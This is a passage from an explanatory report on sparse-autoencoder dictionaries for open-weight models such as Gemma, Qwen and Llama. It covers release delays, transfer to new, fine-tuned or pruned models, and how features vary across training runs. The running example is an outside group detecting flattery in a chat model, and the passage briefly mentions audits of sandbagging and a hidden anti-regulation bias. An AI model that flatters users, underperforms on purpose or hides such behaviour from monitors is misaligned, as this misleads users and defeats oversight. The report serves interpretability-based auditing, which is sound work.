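Another limitation is that Qwen's SAEs keep only a fixed number of features at each token, the 50 or 100 strongest, and set the rest to zero. Google's SAEs use thresholds instead, so the number of active features can vary from token to token. If a flattery feature ranks 51st at some token in the dictionary that keeps 50, the readout will omit it, however strong it is. The group can avoid this by reading the values before the cut, which Qwen's sample code already calculates. It should treat them with caution, because the dictionary was optimized using only the features that were kept.

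Readings at the first token are also doubtful. The Qwen team removed unusually large activations from the training data to keep training stable. These were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token of each text. The dictionary therefore had little data for learning what the model does at that token, and it would be better for the group to leave the token out of its comparisons.

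Adam Karvonen, a researcher outside Alibaba, has filled part of the main gap with a dictionary for layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, not the base version. Neuronpedia hosts the dictionary, which has about the same width as Alibaba's and an L0 of 80. The group could look for flattery with both dictionaries at that layer. If only Karvonen's has a clear feature for it, chat training is one possible reason, but the dictionaries also differ in who trained them and how.

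### Why developers leave gaps

The computing power required is enough to explain many of the gaps. Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% as much computing power as was used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. At the speed they report, training one dictionary with 131,000 features on 8 billion tokens takes about a day on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, not counting the computation needed to run Gemma and produce the activations.

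Storing activations also adds to the cost. The activations for one site at one layer of the 9B model took up about 100 tebibytes (roughly 110 terabytes), and the whole project saved about 20 pebibytes (1 pebibyte is 1,024 tebibytes). Covering all three sites at each of the 27B model's 46 layers would have required 138 sets of activations instead of three, which would take up more than 13 pebibytes even if each set were only as large as the 9B model's. The researchers calculated that storing activations was usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them whenever they were needed.

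Tools that span layers take even more compute to train. In a cross-layer transcoder, features at each layer need a separate set of weights for every later layer they help to predict, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues found that these tools took much more compute to train than single-layer ones, even with specialised code that reduced the computation. To save time, they started from single-layer dictionaries that were already trained.

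Researchers also train what their own work needs. Lieberum and colleagues wanted to support the study of circuits, the chains of features through which a model computes something, which requires dictionaries for every layer and site. They trained the few dictionaries for the 9B chat model to compare them with the base ones. The Qwen team presents its suite mainly as a tool for developing models. It shows that features from residual-stream dictionaries can be used to steer outputs, find overlap between benchmarks, sort training data and reduce faults such as unwanted switches of language. A gap that hinders an auditor who wants to know where a behaviour comes from may not have mattered to the people who trained the suite.

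These constraints would leave gaps in the work of any developer or outside group, so a missing dictionary for a particular layer or chat model is not by itself evidence that the developer wanted to hide something.

### Other open-weight developers

Meta has published one much smaller set of dictionaries, for a model of its own. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) used transcoders to map the computation behind each step of a model's reasoning. They found that incorrect steps had recognisable patterns of computation, which differed between kinds of task. They could also correct some of the faulty reasoning by changing individual transcoder features.

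Meta has released the transcoders from this work as *TopK Transcoder Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct*. They have the advantage for a monitor of being built for a chat model and trained on text from RedPajama-V2, a public dataset that outsiders can inspect. But they cover only the MLPs of one model, and the licence excludes commercial use, so a firm that sells audits would probably need Meta's permission.

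Outside groups have released more interpretability tools for Llama than Meta has. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024), most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, trained 256 SAEs covering every layer and sublayer of the Llama 3.1 8B base model. Goodfire's dictionaries cover only layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B and layer 19 of the 8B model. This may have affected the AuditBench and sandbagging experiments, which used the 70B dictionary, because a concept that was hard to read at layer 50 would have been hard to find with it.

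OpenAI has published a dictionary for GPT-2 Small, one of its early open models, which Neuronpedia lists among its releases. For the much newer gpt-oss-20b, the dictionary on Neuronpedia's model page, *gpt-oss-20b* (2025), was made by an outside researcher, Andy Arditi. Anyone who uses it to monitor the model relies on Arditi's choices of layers and training text instead of relying on OpenAI for a dictionary.

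Similarly, Fudan's OpenMOSS team made a suite of dictionaries for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model. These dictionaries do not fit R1 itself, which is far larger and has a different architecture.

It is unclear whether DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, Xiaomi or Mistral has published a dictionary for any of its own models. All five release open weights, but none of the suites described here is theirs. This is weak evidence that they have published none, because a developer can post a dictionary on its own download page with little publicity, as part of the material for a single paper. Someone who wants to monitor one of these companies' models should search the company's repositories before deciding to train a dictionary or do without one.

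## How long do outsiders wait for a new model's dictionary, and can the old one serve meanwhile?

A developer has a model's weights before anyone else, so it could train dictionaries early and release them the same day as the model. But outside monitors of recent Gemma and Qwen models have waited between one month and a year for dictionaries. The table shows this release lag, the time from a model's release to the developer's release of dictionaries for it.

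| Model family | Model released | Developer's dictionaries released | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | June 2024 | 31 July 2024 | One to two months |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | 19 December 2025 | About nine months |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | April 2026 | About a year |
| Qwen3.5 (27B and 35B-A3B) | 25 February 2026 | April 2026 | One to two months |
| Gemma 4 | 2 April 2026 | None listed by Google in August 2026 | At least four months |

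### Where the time goes

Google DeepMind (2024) announced the first Gemma Scope at the end of July 2024, soon after Gemma 2. The wait for the second suite was much longer, about nine months. Doolpa's *Google Releases Gemma 4* (2026), an article on a technology site, dates Gemma 3 to March 2025, and McDougall and colleagues released Gemma Scope 2 that December. For this larger suite, the team stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first, and trained dictionaries with more than a trillion parameters in total.

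The technical paper by McDougall and colleagues is dated 16 September 2025, three months before the release. It also cites research from October, so its date does not prove that the dictionaries were ready in September. Some users probably did get them early, because the paper's list of contributions credits McDougall with leading "early access" as well as the public release.

Alibaba's two lags differ because it released dictionaries for two generations at once. Alibaba (2026) began the Qwen3.5 series on 16 February with a 397-billion-parameter model, which Qwen-Scope does not cover. The 27B and 35B-A3B models, which it does cover, followed on 25 February (Zhang and Xing, *Alibaba Expands Qwen Open Source Push with Three New Mid-Size Models*). The Qwen team used the same training pipeline for both generations and released dictionaries for these two models within about two months. The year-long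 wait for Qwen3 is therefore probably due more to when the team started than to how long the training took.

No release date is known for a Gemma 4 dictionary. Google released the model family on 2 April 2026 (Seroter, 2026, *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud*). Google's main announcement, *Gemma 4*, describes four sizes and lists more than a dozen tools that could run or fine-tune the models from the first day, but it mentions no interpretability tools. In June, Google added a fifth size for laptops (Lacombe and Martins, 2026, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*). In August, Google's documentation for Gemma Scope still covered only Gemma 3 and Gemma 2.

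Google may have released something since, or may do so soon. If Gemma 4's dictionaries take as long as Gemma 3's did, they will arrive in January 2027. Meanwhile, outsiders can use a dictionary for layer 21 of one Gemma 4 model, E4B. Decode Research released it in May and hosts it on Neuronpedia, which it runs.

### The wait for labels

A monitor who needs labels still has to wait after a developer releases a dictionary. On 28 January 2026, 40 days after Google released Gemma Scope 2, the weights were final but Neuronpedia was still finishing the labels and dashboards for some models (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*). A dashboard is a web page for one feature that shows the texts that activate it most strongly. Neuronpedia expected to finish by 14 February, 57 days after the release.

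The size of the suite partly explains the delay, since Neuronpedia had to make more than 64 million features from ten models searchable. The university group looking for flattery could have downloaded the dictionary in December and immediately compared flattering answers with plain ones. But if its model was among those not yet searchable, the group could not have searched the labels for "praise" and would have had to collect its own example texts to find out what the top features meant.

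### Dictionaries that arrive late in a model's life

A nine-month lag is long compared with the time a Gemma generation stays the newest. Gemma 2 was Google's newest open-weight generation for about nine months, and outsiders had dictionaries for it for all but the first month or two. Gemma 3 was the newest for about a year, but Gemma Scope 2 came out only 104 days before Gemma 4, so outsiders had no suite from Google for nearly three quarters of that time. If Neuronpedia met its February target, they had a complete set of labels for the last 47 days before Gemma 4.

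Alibaba released no dictionaries for Qwen3 while it was the newest generation. Qwen3.5 had been out for at least six weeks when Qwen-Scope appeared.

People keep their copies of an open-weight model and build on them after its successor arrives. Google counts more than 400 million downloads of Gemma models and more than 100,000 variants. A late dictionary can still help someone audit the older models that remain in use. But it cannot help in the first months after a release, when outsiders know least about a model's faults and many organisations are deciding whether to adopt it.

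### Why a new model needs a new dictionary

During those months, a monitor cannot always use the previous model's dictionary. An activation in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 numbers and one in Qwen3.5-27B has 5,120, so a dictionary for the smaller model cannot take the larger model's activations as input.

Qwen3.5-9B is a more dangerous case. *Qwen-Scope* reports that the model's activations have 4,096 numbers, the same as Qwen3-8B's, and that the two models' dictionaries have the same width. A monitor could pass the new model's activations through the old dictionary, and the code would run and return a list of active features with their old labels. Those labels would probably be wrong, because nothing in training makes two separately trained models use the same direction for the same concept.

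A toy case shows how reusing the old dictionary goes wrong. Suppose the old model represents flattery along the direction (1, 0) and legal language along (0, 1), and the dictionary has one feature for each. The new model has learned the same two concepts, but their directions are rotated by 90 degrees, so flattery lies along (0, 1) and legal language along (−1, 0).

| Text | Old model's activation | New model's activation | Old dictionary's reading of the new model |
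|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery, strength 3 | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | Legal language, strength 3; no reconstruction error |
| Legal language, strength 3 | (0, 3) | (−3, 0) | No active features; 100% of the activation unexplained |

The monitor can see from the large error on the second text that something is wrong. It has no such sign on the first text, because the dictionary rebuilds the activation perfectly while giving it the wrong label. In a real model, with thousands of dimensions and only 50 or 100 active features allowed, a mismatched dictionary would usually rebuild most activations badly, so the monitor would probably notice the mismatch.

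The monitor could estimate a rotation by running both models on the same texts, then rotate the dictionary to match. That would be enough if rotation were the only difference, but separately trained models can also learn different concepts or process the same ones at different depths. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and Qwen3.5-9B has 32, so it isn't obvious which layers correspond. The Qwen team describes each of its dictionaries as belonging to "a specific layer of a specific model". A monitor moving from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 should expect the same difficulty.

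### Fine-tuned versions of the same model

Most of those 100,000 Gemma variants will never have a dictionary of their own, however quickly Google works. Their makers typically fine-tuned an existing Gemma model, training it further from its released weights. The old dictionary is much more likely to work on such a variant than on a model trained from scratch, because fine-tuning need not rearrange the directions the weights already use.

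Google made its dictionaries for the chat models from those for the base models, which was faster than starting afresh. McDougall and colleagues cite a 2024 post by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*, as evidence that this typically requires replacing only a small share of the features and preserves reconstruction and interpretability. The post predates Gemma 3, and its finding holds usually rather than always, so there is reason to check each new pair of models.

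Each chat dictionary in Gemma Scope 2 began as a copy of a base dictionary, so a monitor can also compare the two directly. The university group could find features whose directions moved far during the extra training and read the texts that activate them. Those features are a reasonable place to look for what chat training changed, although some of the movement will come from differences in the text Google used to train the dictionaries.

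Two experiments described earlier suggest that a dictionary works less well on a changed model if it isn't adjusted. Gemma Scope did better on harmful prompts after further training on chat data, and in AuditBench a dictionary for the original Llama helped little on fine-tuned versions. It did give a useful lead on the bias against AI regulation, probably because the original Llama already had the relevant concepts. An old dictionary is most likely to reveal a new behaviour when the behaviour draws on concepts the original model already had.

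### Compressed versions

Many people run a compressed version of an open-weight model because it needs less memory or computing power. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) directly measured how well dictionaries transfer to such a version in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*. They removed half of the weights in the attention and MLP parts of Gemma 2 2B, scoring each weight by its size multiplied by the typical strength of its input and deleting the lowest-scoring ones. They then applied the original Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 to the pruned model and compared them with new dictionaries trained on it.

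In the residual stream, the original dictionary explained 86.7% of the variance in the activations and the new one explained 88.3%. The original had the better delta loss, at 0.109 against 0.172 (lower is better). For attention outputs, the gap in variance explained was wider, with 80.2% for the original and 85.9% for the new one.

Gupte and colleagues also tested whether they could use residual-stream features to change one fact about something, such as the country a city is in, without changing other facts about it. The new dictionary scored higher on all three facts about cities, and the original on all three facts about Nobel prizewinners. On these results, a monitor with a pruned Gemma 2 2B would gain little by training a new residual-stream dictionary.

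The comparison has two weaknesses. Gupte and colleagues tested every dictionary on the pruned model only, so their figures do not show how much pruning worsened the original dictionary's performance. They also trained their new dictionaries on the Pile, a public text collection, because they believed Google had used it for Gemma Scope, but Lieberum and colleagues had trained Gemma Scope on text like Gemma's own pretraining data. The gap between the dictionaries therefore reflects different training text as well as different models.

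Pruning is also an easy test because it only deletes weights, so the model gains no new concepts that the dictionary would lack. The result may not extend to quantization, which stores each weight with less precision. Google suggests quantization for running the larger Gemma 4 models on consumer hardware, but Gupte and colleagues leave testing it to future work.

### What a good average can hide

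A monitor who applies an old dictionary to a fine-tuned model will start by checking the reconstruction error. The dictionary doesn't fit if the error is much higher than on the original model. If the error is about the same, the dictionary still fits most of what the model does, but it could be missing the behaviour that fine-tuning added.

Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model a new way to flatter people. The behaviour appears at one token in 10,000, and at those tokens a fifth of the activation's squared length lies along a direction the old dictionary lacks. If activations are about the same length at every token, the average share left unexplained rises by 0.2 ÷ 10,000, or 0.002 percentage points, for example from 13.3% to 13.302%. In the pruning experiment, which counts as a success for the old dictionary, the difference between the two residual-stream dictionaries was 800 times as large.

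Test text can miss the behaviour entirely. Unless they say otherwise, McDougall and colleagues evaluated their dictionaries on text like Gemma 3's pretraining data, and they measured reconstruction on about two million tokens of it. A model that flatters people only when they share their own writing might never do so in a sample of web pages and books. Low reconstruction error on that sample is weak evidence that the dictionary works well on the conversations a monitor needs to check.

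The university group can do better by measuring the error separately on its flattering and plain answers. If the error is higher on the flattering ones, the model is probably doing something the dictionary doesn't cover, though the group can't tell what from the error alone. If the error is the same on both, the group still can't rule out a new concept, because existing features may be rebuilding the new direction under their old labels, as happened with flattery in the toy case.

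A more direct approach is to train one dictionary, called a crosscoder, on both versions of the model. The researcher runs both versions on the same texts, and each feature gets one direction for the original model and another for the fine-tuned one. A feature whose direction is close to zero in the original but not in the fine-tuned version may represent something that fine-tuning added. McDougall and colleagues mention this use, but Google trained the crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2 only on several layers of a single model, so monitors who wanted to compare two models would have to train their own.

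The group could also subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same texts and study the difference, which requires no dictionary. McDougall and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Minder, Dumas and colleagues whose title gives its main finding, *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces in activation differences*. A developer's full chat training changes more things at once than narrow fine-tuning does, so the difference it leaves may be harder to read. McDougall and colleagues still consider it an open problem whether SAEs can detect the traces of fine-tuning.

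### No promise of a successor

Google DeepMind did not promise dictionaries for Gemma 4 or any later model when it announced Gemma Scope 2. The Qwen team calls its suite an open foundation for community-driven research on Qwen models, which is not a commitment to cover the next generation. A monitor who builds a method around one of these suites has to plan for the possibility that its developer will not release another.

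One reason to expect another suite from Google is that the team released Gemma Scope 2 even though it had already given fundamental SAE research a lower priority. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, it said it still hoped the dictionaries would be useful to the community. McDougall and colleagues are also still interested in using SAEs to trace circuits and debug strange behaviour. They are less excited about inventing new kinds of SAE, but dictionaries for Gemma 4 would not need a new kind. However, the technical paper credits McDougall, one of its six authors, with leading the bulk of the project, so a change in McDougall's job or assignment could delay or prevent a third suite.

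If Google did stop, monitors could keep using the dictionaries they have, because the licence lets anyone store and share copies and a dictionary for a fixed set of weights does not go out of date. But those dictionaries would apply to fewer and fewer of the models that people use.

Monitors might also stop getting repairs. Users of the first Gemma Scope found flaws in it, and McDougall and colleagues say they resolved some of them in the second suite with Matryoshka training, which arranges a dictionary's features in nested groups. This reduces absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one activates in its place. In an example from Gupte and colleagues, a feature for Asia might stay inactive when the text mentions India. A flattery feature with the same flaw could miss one kind of flattery every time. Google made this improvement in the dictionaries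 for Gemma 3, but its documentation refers people working with Gemma 2 to the original suite.

A group that expects to monitor several generations of a model can limit what it loses at each change by keeping its pairs of flattering and plain answers. These are ordinary text, so the group can run them through a new model as soon as the weights are public and train a probe on the activations the same day. Its feature numbers, labels and alarm thresholds belong to one dictionary and will be useless for the next model.

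## How much do findings depend on which dictionary is used?

Feature numbers, labels and alarm thresholds don't carry over to a second dictionary for the same model either. Suppose two teams each train a dictionary on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B and search it for flattery. One might find a single clear feature, while the other finds three narrow ones or none. Neither has necessarily made a mistake, because a dictionary depends on chance and its makers' choices as well as on the model. In experiments since 2025, individual features often failed to reappear when researchers trained a new dictionary, but overall performance scores changed much less.

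### Random starting values

An SAE's matrices start as random numbers, which training adjusts step by step to lower the loss. Many settings of the matrices give a similarly low loss, and the starting values influence which one training reaches. A number called the seed determines the starting values, so researchers can change the seed and keep everything else the same.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M, a small open model. Each SAE had about 32,000 features, and both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. An SAE's features have no natural order, so the researchers used an algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular.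 They paired the features once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

The two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, the largest model in the experiment, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared only 30%.

Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to fragments of longer words. A team with only that other dictionary would probably never have learned that the model had a direction for those citations.

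Overlap was lower when dictionaries were wider or allowed more features to be active at once, and higher when they were trained for longer. SAEs with the older L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features. Qwen-Scope uses TopK SAEs.

If a feature appears in one training run but not in a second, it may be missing from most runs or from only a few. To tell these cases apart, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features. They took the features of one SAE and counted, for each one, how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but relatively few features were close to that average. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a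 smaller group reappeared in almost none.

An outside monitor cannot easily repeat this check on a developer's suite. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained a new set of SAEs because no public release included a second seed. Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind told them every SAE in the original Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Features in two of those dictionaries may therefore resemble each other partly because of the shared seed, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

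### The amount and choice of training text

A dictionary trained on little text can perform well and still contain different features from one trained on more. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's test for shared features. For TopK-style SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that matched the reference was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For SAEs with the L1 penalty, the shares were 28%, 41% and 47%.

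The experiment doesn't show whether the features stop changing by 500 million tokens, the amount Alibaba used for Qwen-Scope, because it has no reference dictionary trained on more tokens.

Findings also depend on which activations the dictionary's makers choose. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples with samples selected to be as varied as possible, which contained more activations that were unusually long. In 79% of comparisons, labels for features learned from the varied samples better predicted the features' activity, but the dictionaries generally reconstructed ordinary activations less well. Makers could reasonably choose different activations from the same text, depending on whether they want readable labels or low reconstruction error.

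### Width, splitting and absorption

Widening an SAE can add new concepts or split existing ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) separated these effects in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by moving features between SAEs. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with widths from 768 to 98,304 features, and also used two from Gemma Scope. If adding a feature from a wider SAE to a narrower one improved the reconstruction, the feature carried information that the narrower SAE lacked, whereas a feature that made the reconstruction worse mostly duplicated information the narrower SAE already had.

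Of the 1,536 features in the second-narrowest SAE, 657 had no close match in the narrowest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". When that feature was active, the narrowest SAE's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the second-narrowest's rose from 2.23 to 2.52. The narrowest SAE therefore missed part of what the model represented at that phrase.

Other features in a wide dictionary are finer versions of features in a narrow one, an effect called feature splitting. A single flattery feature in a narrow dictionary might become separate features in a wide one for praising a user's writing, business ideas and questions. A monitor who bases an alarm on only the strongest of these will miss the other kinds of flattery.

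Features can also combine. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, so only one has to be active. Because training rewards few active features, it can favour the nine combinations even though they add no information.

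The researchers tested for such combinations by training a second SAE on the feature directions of a wide SAE instead of on the model's activations. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. The researchers concluded that no single width gives a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

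Absorption, where a specific feature activates in place of a general one, makes splitting harder to notice. Suppose a model gives 100 flattering answers, 60 of them about users' writing. A narrow dictionary's flattery feature might activate on all 100. A wider dictionary's general flattery feature might activate on only 40, because a feature for praising writing has absorbed the rest. If two groups each used one of these dictionaries and counted activations of the feature labelled "flattery", their reported rates for the same model would differ by a factor of 2.5.

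The university group can reduce this risk by ranking features by how well they separate the flattering answers from the plain ones in its pairs, then treating all the features that do so as one set. It would still need enough examples of each kind of flattery to find the narrower features.

### Preprocessing and the most important features

Before training a dictionary, its makers decide whether to rescale activations or remove extreme ones. This choice can greatly affect the result because some models produce massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few entries at a few tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied middle layers in ten models and found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction.

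A small example shows why this makes dictionaries differ. Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0) and the activation is (60, 0). Dictionary A has a feature along (1, 0), and a value of 60 on that feature reconstructs the activation exactly. Dictionary B has features along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). A value of 50 on each also reconstructs the activation exactly, because the first coordinates add to 60 and the second coordinates cancel.

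If a monitor removes the first of B's features to see what it does, the reconstruction becomes (30, −40), which has only half of the original signal and a large component that the model never produced. The model's predictions may get much worse, which would make the feature look important even though it was only part of one arbitrary way to rebuild the dominant direction. A dictionary trained from another seed may use different parts.

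Delisle and Tan found this pattern in real models. They ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the model's next-token predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. In Qwen2.5-7B, only 6% of the top 50 recurred. But in the two Gemma 2 models they tested, 87% and 92% of the top features recurred.

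TopK training limits how many features are active but not how large their values are, so it does not favor A's total of 60 over B's total of 100. When the researchers added a penalty on the total to their GPT-2 SAEs, the share of top features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards also raised the share in the affected models, from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

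A monitor with a finished dictionary can make a simpler correction by excluding from the ranking any feature that points noticeably along the dominant direction. In the experiment, this removed at most 4% of the active features, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recurred.

The dominant direction also distorts reconstruction scores. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs for Qwen2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of all variance but failed to explain 33% of the variance outside that direction. In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share of variance outside the dominant direction was typically about twice the overall unexplained share. In Qwen-Scope, it was about 99 times as large when Delisle and Tan tested on all activations, but the two shares were almost equal after they removed roughly the most extreme 0.8%. The Qwen team did not state the cutoff it used to remove such activations during training, so outsiders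 who want to reproduce its dictionaries have to guess it.

### Why similar dictionaries give different readings

Even if two teams obtained the same directions, their encoders could activate different features on the same text. A dictionary with all three directions from the example above could rebuild (60, 0) with one feature at 60 or two at 50 each. Both reconstructions are exact and allowed if the limit is two active features. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that this ambiguity can occur even when training always recovers the same dictionary.

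TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M from different seeds had fairly similar feature directions, with an average similarity of 0.81 after the features were paired. But of the features active in either SAE at a given token, only about 40% were active in both. Each SAE had 40 active features per token, so the two shared about 23.

The cutoff that decides which features are active adds to the disagreement. Li used five public pairs of TopK SAEs for small Pythia models, each pair covering two neighbouring layers. Setting one active feature to zero at the earlier layer changed which features were active at the next in 74% to 89% of cases. Many features score just below the cutoff, so a small change can make one active and displace another.

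The choice of dictionary matters for attribution graphs, which show how features at one layer influence those at the next. Li trained SAEs from six random seeds and tried to rebuild one seed's graph from another's. Only a fifth of the decoder directions in one SAE could be matched well enough by a single direction in the other, so Li allowed combinations of several. These combinations recovered 85% of the graph, measured by the squared size of its entries. The figure fell to 47% when the second graph included only the features that were active in its own SAE. Adding back the tenth of inactive features closest to the activation cutoff reversed 73% of that drop, while adding back a random tenth reversed 11%.

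Two teams may both have a flattery feature in their dictionaries and still disagree about whether it is active, unless they compare its scores before applying the activation cutoff.

### Estimating how much one dictionary misses

The experiments give very different figures for overlap:

| Source | What differed | Model and width | Share of features with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Seed | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | 30% |
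| Paulo and Belrose | Seed | Pythia-160M, 32,000 | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Seed | GPT-2, 16,000 | About 75% on average |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 50 or 500 million training tokens | Gemma 2 2B | 29% (TopK-style) |
| Leask and colleagues | Width | GPT-2, 1,536 compared with 768 | 57% of the wider SAE's features |

These figures are not directly comparable, because the models and layers differ and some of the researchers also required the encoder directions to match. The 30% for Llama comes from the dictionary closest in size to those developers release, so it is a useful starting point for a rough estimate.

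Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and checking what share of a second catch carries marks. The same method, called capture–recapture, can be applied to dictionaries. Suppose there are $N$ findable features, and two dictionaries each contain $n$ of them, drawn at random. The second dictionary should then contain the same share of the first dictionary's features as it does of all features:

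$$\frac{0.3n}{n} = \frac{n}{N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N = \frac{n}{0.3} \approx 3.3n$$

For the Llama dictionaries, $N$ would be about 437,000. One dictionary would contain 30% of the findable features, and the two together would contain 1.7$n$ of them, or 51%.

This estimate is too high if some unmatched features are noise. Suppose two dictionaries of 100 features share 30, and half of the 70 unmatched features in each are noise. Each dictionary then has 65 real features, so the estimate becomes 65 × 65 ÷ 30, or about 141. Each dictionary would contain 46% of the real features instead of 30%.

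The estimate is too low if some features are easier to find than others. Suppose each dictionary has 100 features, and 25 easy ones turn up in every dictionary. The other 75 come from a large pool of difficult ones, and two dictionaries share only 5 of them. The overlap is still 30%, but the difficult pool has about 75 × 75 ÷ 5 = 1,125 features, so one dictionary contains less than 9% of the total.

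Paulo and Belrose's results with nine seeds show that some features are easier to find than others. If every feature in one Pythia dictionary had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each of the other eight, only 0.58⁸, or about 1.3%, would appear in none of them. The actual figure was about 35%. Some of those features may be noise and others may be real but hard to find, and the overlap alone does not show how many are of each kind.

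Counting matched features can also understate how much information two dictionaries share. A 30% overlap does not mean that the second dictionary has lost 70% of the information in the first, because a feature with no match may still be a combination of several features in the other dictionary, as in Li's experiment. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that rarely recurred individually still occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. Different seeds seem to divide up the same information in that region in different ways.

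### What tends to stay the same

Features that recur across runs tend to be more useful than those that don't. In the GPT-2 experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, features found in at least 95% of runs were active on an average of 0.44% of tokens, compared with 0.18% for those found in at most 5%. The researchers then removed groups of features from the reconstruction, removing four times as many of the rarely recurring features to compensate for their lower activity. Removing the recurring features still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

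Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive relationship between importance and recurrence across all GPT-2 features. The most important features were the least likely to recur, but this result concerns only the very top of the ranking, where the features that rebuild the dominant direction are concentrated.

A feature's description also gives some indication of whether it will recur. Gerasimov and colleagues found the word "substring" in 39% of the descriptions of rarely recurring features and 11% of the descriptions of recurring ones. The recurring features more often concerned phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings. Given only the description, GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy. This is some reason to expect a broad concept such as flattery to recur, although the study used GPT-2, which is much smaller than the models that monitors care about.

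However, frequency and importance are averages over ordinary text, so they poorly predict whether a feature for a rare fault will recur. Frequent activity also does not guarantee that a feature will recur, since Paulo and Belrose found a significant number of unmatched features that were active more often than features shared by all nine seeds.

Different dictionaries can also do about equally well on a task. Ghosh and colleagues tested how well the single best feature could detect a chosen concept. SAEs trained on 5 million tokens scored about as well as the reference SAE trained on 500 million, even though only 2% of the features matched in the TopK-style comparison. Nelson and colleagues compared four kinds of SAE whose consistency between runs varied considerably, and all four detected chosen concepts with 90.6% to 90.9% accuracy. In both experiments, scores varied more on tasks that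 change features, such as removing a misleading correlation.

A team that trains a flattery detector on dictionary features therefore has less reason to worry about the choice of dictionary than a team that reads feature labels to look for unknown faults. The detector can use any features that carry the necessary information, whereas the team reading labels needs the dictionary to have a recognisable feature for the fault.

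### More consistent training methods

Some of the variation comes from the SAE's encoder, which estimates the feature values in a single quick pass. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder with a procedure that searches for the best few features for each activation separately, a method they call ConSDL. On real vision and language models, ConSDL's agreement between seeds was 17.6% higher for feature directions and 35.9% higher for feature values than the average of six kinds of SAE.

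They also tested the methods on artificial data, where the true features are known. TopK SAEs recovered the directions of about 3,000 features almost perfectly, with an average similarity of 0.98, but the average fell to 0.18 when there were about 12,000 features. All the SAE types did worse when some features were much rarer than others. This may help explain why SAEs recovered so few known features in Korznikov and colleagues' test but did well in other artificial tests. ConSDL recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings.

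Methods whose runs agreed with each other also tended to recover the true features. This supports using agreement between dictionaries as a sign that a feature is real, at least when the dictionaries are trained with independent seeds.

Good results on artificial data do not always carry over to language models. Nelson and colleagues gave their SAE a more powerful, multi-step encoder. Its runs agreed almost perfectly on artificial data, but on Pythia-160M they agreed slightly less than those of an ordinary TopK SAE. ConSDL improved agreement on real models, but it performs a separate search for every activation, which takes more computation than a single pass through an encoder. Gemma Scope and Qwen-Scope both use ordinary encoders, so monitors who rely on them do not benefit from ConSDL.

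### Drawing conclusions from one dictionary or two

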